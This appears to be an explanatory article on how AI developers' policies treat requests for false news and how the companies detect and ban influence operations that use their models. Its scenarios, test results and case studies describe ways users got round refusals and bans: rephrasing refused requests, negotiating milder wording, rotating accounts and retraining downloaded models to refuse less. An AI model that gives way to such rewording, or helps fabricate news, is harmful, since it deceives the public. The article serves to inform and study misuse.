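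How well seeding works is less certain. Anthropic's report on the fake local news sites run by a French advertising agency didn't specify whether they rose in search rankings or appeared in AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal. The same article cites a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of enforcing Google's spam rules at the source. Google can examine the published sites but may not know who wrote them, and Anthropic may never learn where the articles ended up, even though it can examine the account used to write them.

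### Automated journalism leaves the high-risk list

The November 2026 policy also removed automated publishing from Anthropic's list of high-risk uses, which required human review and disclosure. Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic probably encouraged review of ordinary news articles rather than requiring it.

In 2025, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the requirements to output for consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. A news agency that sold automated match reports to newspapers then probably fell outside them, while a newspaper that published automated reports for its own readers was still covered.

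Publishing is no longer among the eleven areas on the current list, and Anthropic doesn't explain why in its post. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic says in the post that the requirements for high-risk recommendations haven't changed, and that it rewrote the section to specify which recommendations the section covers.

All eleven areas in the new text concern advice to a person or a decision about one, such as diagnosing an illness or refusing a loan. Anthropic expressly excludes general information that isn't applied to an individual's circumstances. A report on a council meeting isn't individual advice or a decision about someone, so Anthropic may have removed the category because it never fitted the review rule. That is a guess, but it would explain how the company could drop the category and still maintain that nothing had changed.

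There is a case for keeping the old policy's provision on journalism, which encouraged an editor to read a report before publication. Journalism can harm people it does not advise, for instance when an automated court report confuses a witness with the defendant. The current high-risk section has no equivalent provision. The ban on misleading information about a person still binds the publisher, but it applies after the mistake is in print. A news site that offers readers personal tax advice still needs a qualified person to review that advice, because the current section lists tax advice.

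### A dam failure written three ways

Three people each ask a model for a short news report saying that the Aldermoor dam has failed and water is heading for the town.

An emergency planner wants a mock news report for a drill. She can't invent the names, as a novelist could, because her staff need to practise closing real roads below a real dam. The participants know it is an exercise, so the report deceives nobody and fits within all four developers' rules. A good draft would put the word "exercise" in the headline and again in the body, in case somebody copies a single paragraph. A video version needs a banner on screen throughout, because a person who sees only the last ten seconds would miss a warning at the start.

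She should also keep the report off the public web, because a chatbot could summarise it and leave out the label. Posting it wouldn't breach Anthropic's seeding clause, since a labelled report doesn't misstate its origin.

The editor of a satirical site might ask for a report that a dam has resigned after sixty years of holding everything back. The headline makes the joke clear even when it is shared without the site's name. If he asks for a deadpan account of forty deaths, only the site's name marks it as satire, and people who receive a screenshot may not see the name. Anthropic's exemption for satire doesn't extend to its rule on events, so the deadpan version is acceptable only if it isn't "misleading". The model can help him and suggest an absurd detail in the first sentence, which would signal the satire and probably improve the joke.

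The last user asks for the report in the style of the town's real newspaper, with today's date, a reporter's byline and a short message for sharing it in neighbourhood groups. Nothing in the request indicates a drill or a joke, and the sharing message suggests that he wants people to believe the report. Posting it would breach Anthropic's rules on misleading information and imitated outlets, OpenAI's ban on deceit, Google's ban on deceptive actions and the Llama policies' ban on disinformation.

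Replacing the real masthead with an invented one wouldn't help him, because residents would still believe that the dam had burst. Anthropic bans fake outlets as well as imitations of real ones. If he posts a Facebook link to an address that mimics the newspaper's, he also breaks Meta's platform rule against "impersonating a trusted domain", whichever model wrote the story.

The model should decline this request, though it could offer a version marked as an exercise. Refusing matters more when the model would also build and publish the site. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* covers a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on websites. It prohibits impersonating organisations, and therefore newspapers, without consent or legal right.

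### Do the models write false news on request?

In one of the earliest tests, in January 2023, NewsGuard prompted ChatGPT with 100 false narratives from its own database, and ChatGPT produced false articles, essays or television scripts for 80 of them. When NewsGuard repeated the test with GPT-4 two months later, the model did so for all 100. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so GPT-4 was more compliant with these prompts, at least at its launch, though both models are now long out of date.

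In October 2025 NewsGuard tested video generation by giving OpenAI's Sora 20 false claims. Sora produced videos supporting 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. With only 20 claims, the underlying rate could be anywhere from a little under 60% to over 90%. Sora has since closed, so this result is also only of historical interest.

| Date | System | False claims tested | Claims the system supported |
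|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | ChatGPT | 100 | 80 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 100 | 100 |
| October 2025 | Sora | 20 | 16 |

How OpenAI replied to these three results is unconfirmed.

These scores measure compliance, which doesn't always breach a usage policy. The teacher with the ten local stories needs a model that will write false news, and her request might look much like one of NewsGuard's prompts. The tests also didn't measure whether anyone believed the articles or videos. They do show that people who wanted false news in these years could usually get it from a mainstream product.

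Google's Veo 3 made fake broadcasts much easier to produce in 2025 because it generated speech along with the video. People used it to make realistic newscasts about events that had never happened. These clips show what the tool could do at its best, but we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeded, because people tend to post only the attempts that worked.

The video tools of late 2026 may refuse more often, but this is unconfirmed. The closest recent evidence is from *FVH-Bench*, which tested eleven still-image generators and found that they refused only about 2% of harmful requests. That result is a reason to doubt that video tools refuse more often, but it doesn't settle the question because their safeguards may differ.

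A small Mozilla Foundation experiment on political advertising bears on how far a written ban constrains a model, though it didn't involve false news. At the time, OpenAI's policy prohibited campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Using an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription, the researchers generated personalised advertisements for a US election in about five minutes. They concluded that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its policies, but the experiment shows only that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI could still have acted against an account that ran such a campaign.

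### Does "misleading" cover too much?

Almost any news story misleads somebody, because headlines leave things out and early reports of a disaster are often wrong. Critics of laws against false information object that a ban on "misleading" content, as opposed to false content, leaves too much to enforcers' judgement. *Vague "Misleading" Standard Chills Speech*, a short critique of a draft law, argues that a test of whether an omission makes a statement "more misleading than true" could deter legitimate selective reporting.

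*Strict Liability for Honest Mistakes*, from the same website, makes the related argument that rules applying regardless of intent can penalise a journalist covering a developing story or an academic presenting preliminary findings, even when both believed what they wrote. Neither critique carries much authority, and both concern laws. A developer can't fine anybody, and a suspended user can switch to another model. But the objection still applies when a reporter who relies on Claude could lose access to it over an honest mistake.

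A reporter might hear from two firefighters that the Aldermoor dam has failed, have Claude write up the story, and publish it within ten minutes. If it turned out that a gate had jammed and the dam was sound, she would have published false information about an event and misled the whole town.

The usual reply is that conditions about intent and disclosure keep such rules from applying too broadly. This is largely true for Google, whose specific clauses on misleading claims require an intention to deceive, which the reporter didn't have. Meta's heading about intentional deception probably protects her too, and OpenAI's word "deceit" doesn't ordinarily cover an honest mistake. Satirists can rely on the same conditions and on their labels.

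The reply is weaker for Anthropic, whose rules on events, health and elections cover "misleading" information without mentioning intent. Anthropic's best answer is to point to the word "Disinformation" in the heading and the policy's stated aim of preventing real-world harm. A sensible reviewer would accept that answer in the reporter's case, particularly if she corrected the story quickly. But she can't rely on disclosure as a defense, because she didn't know there was anything to disclose.

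Anthropic could settle the matter by adding "knowingly" to those rules. But people also spread false stories they sincerely believe, and a needless evacuation at night is just as dangerous when the person who raised the alarm meant well. An intent condition would also let liars claim they were mistaken. That claim is often impossible to disprove for a single article, so developers have a reason to prefer the broader wording. It is much less plausible from someone who has also invented a newspaper to print the story in, so the rules on hidden origin can be strict without endangering honest reporters.

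## How breaches are detected and punished

A user who requests a convincing fake report of a burst dam can lose their account if the developer detects it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all combine automated systems with staff who investigate suspicious use. Google has published the clearest account of what happens after detection.

### From detection to appeal

Google says its systems and reviewers look for signs such as attempts to get round safety protections or the use of generated content in scams. If they confirm a breach, Google notifies the user in the product or by email. After repeated breaches, it may restrict the user's access to its AI tools, their Google account, or both. Anyone whose account Google has restricted can appeal through a link in the notice.

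A first breach might therefore bring only a notice, though Google doesn't promise that. A restriction can cut a user off from much more than a chatbot, since many people keep their email and photographs in the same account. Google describes an appeal only for people under a restriction, so a novelist who receives a notice about her bank letter may have no way to contest it before a second notice puts her account at risk. Google's explanation contains no figures on notices, restrictions or successful appeals.

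Anthropic's policy allows responses milder than a ban, such as a warning, but its published cases are about bans. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found most of the influence operations (coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them) through its own detection systems and investigations, and at least two through outside tips. After banning a group, it builds automated detection based on the group's habits and shares identifying details, such as web domains, with other companies.

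Meta runs social networks as well as AI models, so it can remove accounts that spread fabricated content even if the content was generated by another company's model. In 2024 it banned Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, Michigan Public reported. Fake accounts linked to the firm had posed as Jewish students and African Americans to post about the war in Gaza. OpenAI found that the same operation had used AI to write comments and invent biographies.

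| Developer | How it finds breaches | Possible sanctions | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Automated systems and human review | Notice; after repeated breaches, limits on AI tools or the Google account | Yes, for restricted accounts |
| Anthropic | Automated detection, investigations, outside tips | Warning, throttling, suspension or termination | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Automated monitoring, human review, outside tips | Loss of access | Unconfirmed |
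| Meta, social networks | Unconfirmed | Removal of accounts and pages, legal letters | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, downloaded models | Only through evidence from elsewhere | Action under the licence, if there is one to enforce | Unconfirmed |

The published cases are a poor basis for counting bans because developers don't always give the number of accounts. Anthropic does in some cases, such as that of the four accounts it removed for supplying Russian state media. OpenAI often writes only of "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts, although its *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) specifies five.

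### Requests that look innocent

OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that look innocent without their context. Its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a gang, probably in Cambodia, that posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. The gang most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. A real lawyer with clients abroad might routinely make the same requests.

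The February report also covers accounts, probably in China, that asked for emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The emails were written as if from employees of "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm. OpenAI conceded that the requests "sometimes resembled plausible recruitment invitation drafting", and it couldn't establish whether anyone had sent the emails. It banned the accounts because of contextual evidence, which included the users' writing in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional ones used in Hong Kong. That is weak evidence by itself, since many mainlanders work in Hong Kong, but the same users had also asked about face-swapping software and the locations of federal offices.

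Stronger evidence usually comes from outside the chat. An investigator can match a batch of generated comments to posts by supposedly unconnected people, or find that a "local" Facebook page is run from another country. A developer that judged each request separately would miss these links.

Some cases are obvious. A man in Bangladesh named his program "fake_news_3.py", and a few workers in a Cambodian romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Models can refuse openly harmful requests, but users often rephrase them. When Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

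How a text is distributed also affects how much harm it does. OpenAI compared posts generated in a single batch by a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, which OpenAI thinks was mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. A filter that examined only the wording would have treated all the posts alike.

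### Fake newsrooms and invented crowds

Anthropic identified the French advertising agency behind the network of about 70 false news sites as LKM Company. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the stories. The articles carried the bylines of invented reporters. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real journalists' work with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different readers.

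The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting. On 11 September 2025 several of them published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that a customer with a stake in that conflict paid for some of the work, but it couldn't identify one. The network's 318 articles about Congo were under 4% of its output, which makes them weak evidence of a customer, though the Congolese page was the most shared in its early weeks.

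Anthropic writes that it stopped the network "early, before it could build an authentic audience". It may be right about the audience, but the agency had already published at least 8,913 articles. The report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the sites ran for at least eleven weeks after the three-minute burst.

A technology company in Istanbul, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a similar service aimed at Malaysian voters. It ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a news site called Malaysia Pulse, which took articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets and removed any sign of their source. The company also used Claude to prepare dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. When Claude objected, the user negotiated milder wording and continued.

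The Bangladeshi operation was much cruder. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false stories in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Each run of the program generated 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, and the total reached at least 1,500 headlines. The stories were meant for livestreams to rural viewers with limited literacy. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which leaves no doubt that the deception was intentional.

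Other operations fabricated public debate as well as news coverage. In late 2025 a group spread across several countries generated articles defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and posted them on Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. The group used other ChatGPT accounts to write comments, and OpenAI found that most of these replied to the operation's own articles.

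One Kenyan case resembles ordinary fake reviews. A single user had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous praise for a minister who had stopped a rise in electricity prices, and used the same method to promote shops and brands. Anthropic removed the account. The company's rule on fake engagement would have covered the advertising even without the political tweets.

### Invented experts in real publications

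An operation that invents an expert can reach a real newspaper's readers instead of having to find readers for a fake one. OpenAI investigated an operation that probably began in Russia after a lead from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages. Many of the operation's articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline appeared on 53 articles online, some of them on mainstream African news sites.

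OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two larger attempts. In the first, people in Iran invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article dated from July 2025, and the pace increased after the US-Iran war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

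Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* explains that the users gave ChatGPT an English draft, asked it to suggest edits to fit a publication's submission requirements, and then requested an email to pitch the piece to the editor. Honest freelancers do the same. One article reached a Florida newspaper, the Port St. Joe Star, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. The publisher hadn't checked who the writer was because he trusted PeaceVoice.

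Even a column with no factual errors would have misled readers about who wrote it, so OpenAI could treat it as deceit.

VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* attributes the campaign to agents of the Iranian regime. But Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that OpenAI couldn't tell whether the people behind it had any link to the government, and thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire. OpenAI banned the accounts, and VOA adds that the London-based site Middle East Monitor took the articles down.

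The second operation, which was Russian, ran a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Using an invented manager, "Mia Clark", it hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The operators also posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that could later embarrass the country. According to the operators' own reports, some schools complied.

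The operators also spread fake audio. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, relaying an NBC News report, describes a May 2026 recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company supposedly warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026), but it also helped with fake documents and audio scripts.

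AI had an even smaller role at the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that OpenAI linked to a Russian operation in August 2026. Its website listed famous scholars and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food chemistry. ChatGPT wrote none of them. The banned users mainly asked it for social media posts promoting the site. One also had it write German-language posts criticizing Ukraine and the EU, and another had it make logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

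Outside checks support OpenAI's account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute had listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank. OpenAI's ban removed the institute's source of promotional posts but could not affect the institute's website.

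### Scams and borrowed identities

The Cambodian gang of false lawyers invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys and ran a website that posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It used ChatGPT to produce fake attorney registration records and a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The gang told victims that they would owe nothing until they got their money back, then demanded a 15% "service fee" in advance.

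A card like that only serves to convince someone that its holder is a lawyer, so a rule on falsified documents would have covered it more directly than OpenAI's general ban on fraud. The translated messages are much harder to detect, because many would look harmless to a reviewer who hadn't seen the card.

Another Cambodian network used ChatGPT for a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. It advertised to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed targets on to human scammers. The scammers' records suggest that they worked on hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and a customer that used its models through the API. Anthropic reports stopping a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users.

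In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking man used Claude to run a local radio station's political coverage. He also forged letters from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie, working from original design files. Anthropic traced him after a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner.

The most elaborate impersonation in Anthropic's report involved a real Iranian activist. People linked to an Iranian opposition group, the MEK, had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that an AI was helping to write the replies. The operators also built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. A leaked conversation might have endangered a contact who spoke frankly to the false activist, even if every message the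 contact received was true.

### How far the fakes travelled

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover content that has spread further.

| Case | Rated by | Category | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
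| Kenyan tweets | Anthropic | One | No sign that they reached real people |
| LKM Company's news sites | Anthropic | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Two | Views in the millions by the operators' own count, unverified |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI | Low Three | Few views for posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Bangladeshi false news | Anthropic | Three | Videos on several channels, with no evidence of a wider audience |
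| Rudnev campaign | OpenAI | Low Four | Few reactions on Facebook, but some articles on regional news sites |
| "Manuel Godsin" | OpenAI | Low Four | Articles on mainstream African news sites |
| Central African radio | Anthropic | Four | Daily broadcasts on FM radio |
| Invented Western journalists | OpenAI | Four | Almost 100 articles in real outlets |
| Social Research Center | OpenAI | Five | False stories that drew official denials |

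The scale measures where content appears, not how many people believe it. The Rudnev campaign reached Category Four because regional news sites carried its articles, yet its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI says Category Three includes some signs of spread to real audiences, while Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi videos that rating without finding any such signs.

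Such operations had little reach in 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its first report on the subject, found that the operators had not significantly increased their audience by using its services. KQED reported that the posts drew few genuine responses, some of them from people calling the posts fake. OpenAI rated the Social Research Center operation Category Five, the highest rating it has given any operation it has stopped. This one case shows that the worst operations can now get further than any OpenAI had reported before, but not that the average operation does.

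Nobody outside the companies can calculate that average, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A student's forged payslip is unlikely to be included, however common such forgeries are.

The choice can also serve the company. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and others connected to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT's user data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in showing that some of the opposition to them is fake. The finding may well be right, but outsiders can check only the public posts, not the ChatGPT records behind them.

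People who run influence operations have managers and customers to impress, so their own figures are no more reliable. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that internal documents from the October cases appeared to inflate the campaigns' success through misleading calculations.

### After the ban

Banned users often come back. In August 2024 OpenAI banned an Iranian operation called STORM-2035, which wrote articles for five websites posing as conservative and progressive news outlets, according to Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI banned accounts tied to the operation again in February 2025, and its report *STORM-2035* (2025) describes the operation returning that June with comments written as if by residents of the countries concerned. The bans may have forced the group to start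 again each time, but they didn't stop it from returning.

A banned user can also move to a competitor. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweets because OpenAI had told it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Sharing tips makes such moves harder, but it works only between companies that can see what their users do.

The Llama 4 policy forbids disinformation and fake reviews, but Meta can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers, and there is no account for it to close. If Meta learned of a breach, it could try to enforce the licence, but it would first have to identify the person and find a court with jurisdiction over them. The model would keep working in the meantime. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to refuse less.

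CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, has reportedly used modified Llama models. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has ever enforced the Llama licence against CopyCop or any other publisher of false news. Meta has no such rule to enforce for Muse Glimmer. OpenAI faces the same practical limit on enforcement with its open-weight models.

Private copies also weaken refusals by models that the developers do control. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help and described the use of locally run models, mostly Chinese. Anthropic banned a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to design a phone surveillance system, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

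The remaining checks are in the places where people publish. Meta can still remove a Facebook page whichever model wrote its articles, and an editor can still ask a new contributor for a video call. These checks come later than a refusal would, but nobody can avoid them by downloading a different model. The privacy of a downloaded model also has honest uses. For example, a novelist can write a bank letter for her novel without worrying that a filter will mistake it for fraud.

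### Honest users banned by mistake

An Iranian reporter in Berlin might write under a pen name to protect her family, use a VPN, type her requests in Persian, and ask ChatGPT to polish her English columns and draft emails to editors. To a reviewer, she would look a lot like the people behind the seven invented journalists. But she is a real reporter with only one byline, and at least one editor probably knows who she is. A reviewer might be able to tell from ChatGPT's records that she uses only one byline, but could hardly use them to prove the rest.

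It is unclear how often developers ban users who haven't broken the rules. Threat reports don't show this, because they describe people whom the company has already judged guilty. The number of successful appeals would give only a minimum, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and others open an account with a competitor instead. As with detectors of AI-written reviews, even a low error rate can affect many people when most users are honest.

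Detecting breaches from behaviour makes appeals harder. A user accused over a particular text can explain it, but one banned for a pattern of logins and posting times may not know what to explain. Developers have a reason to keep these signals secret, since a real operator would use the explanation to avoid detection. They could still tell the user which rule they think she broke and roughly when. The reporter could then send them her published columns and the name of an editor who has met her, though this would help only if a person reads the appeal.
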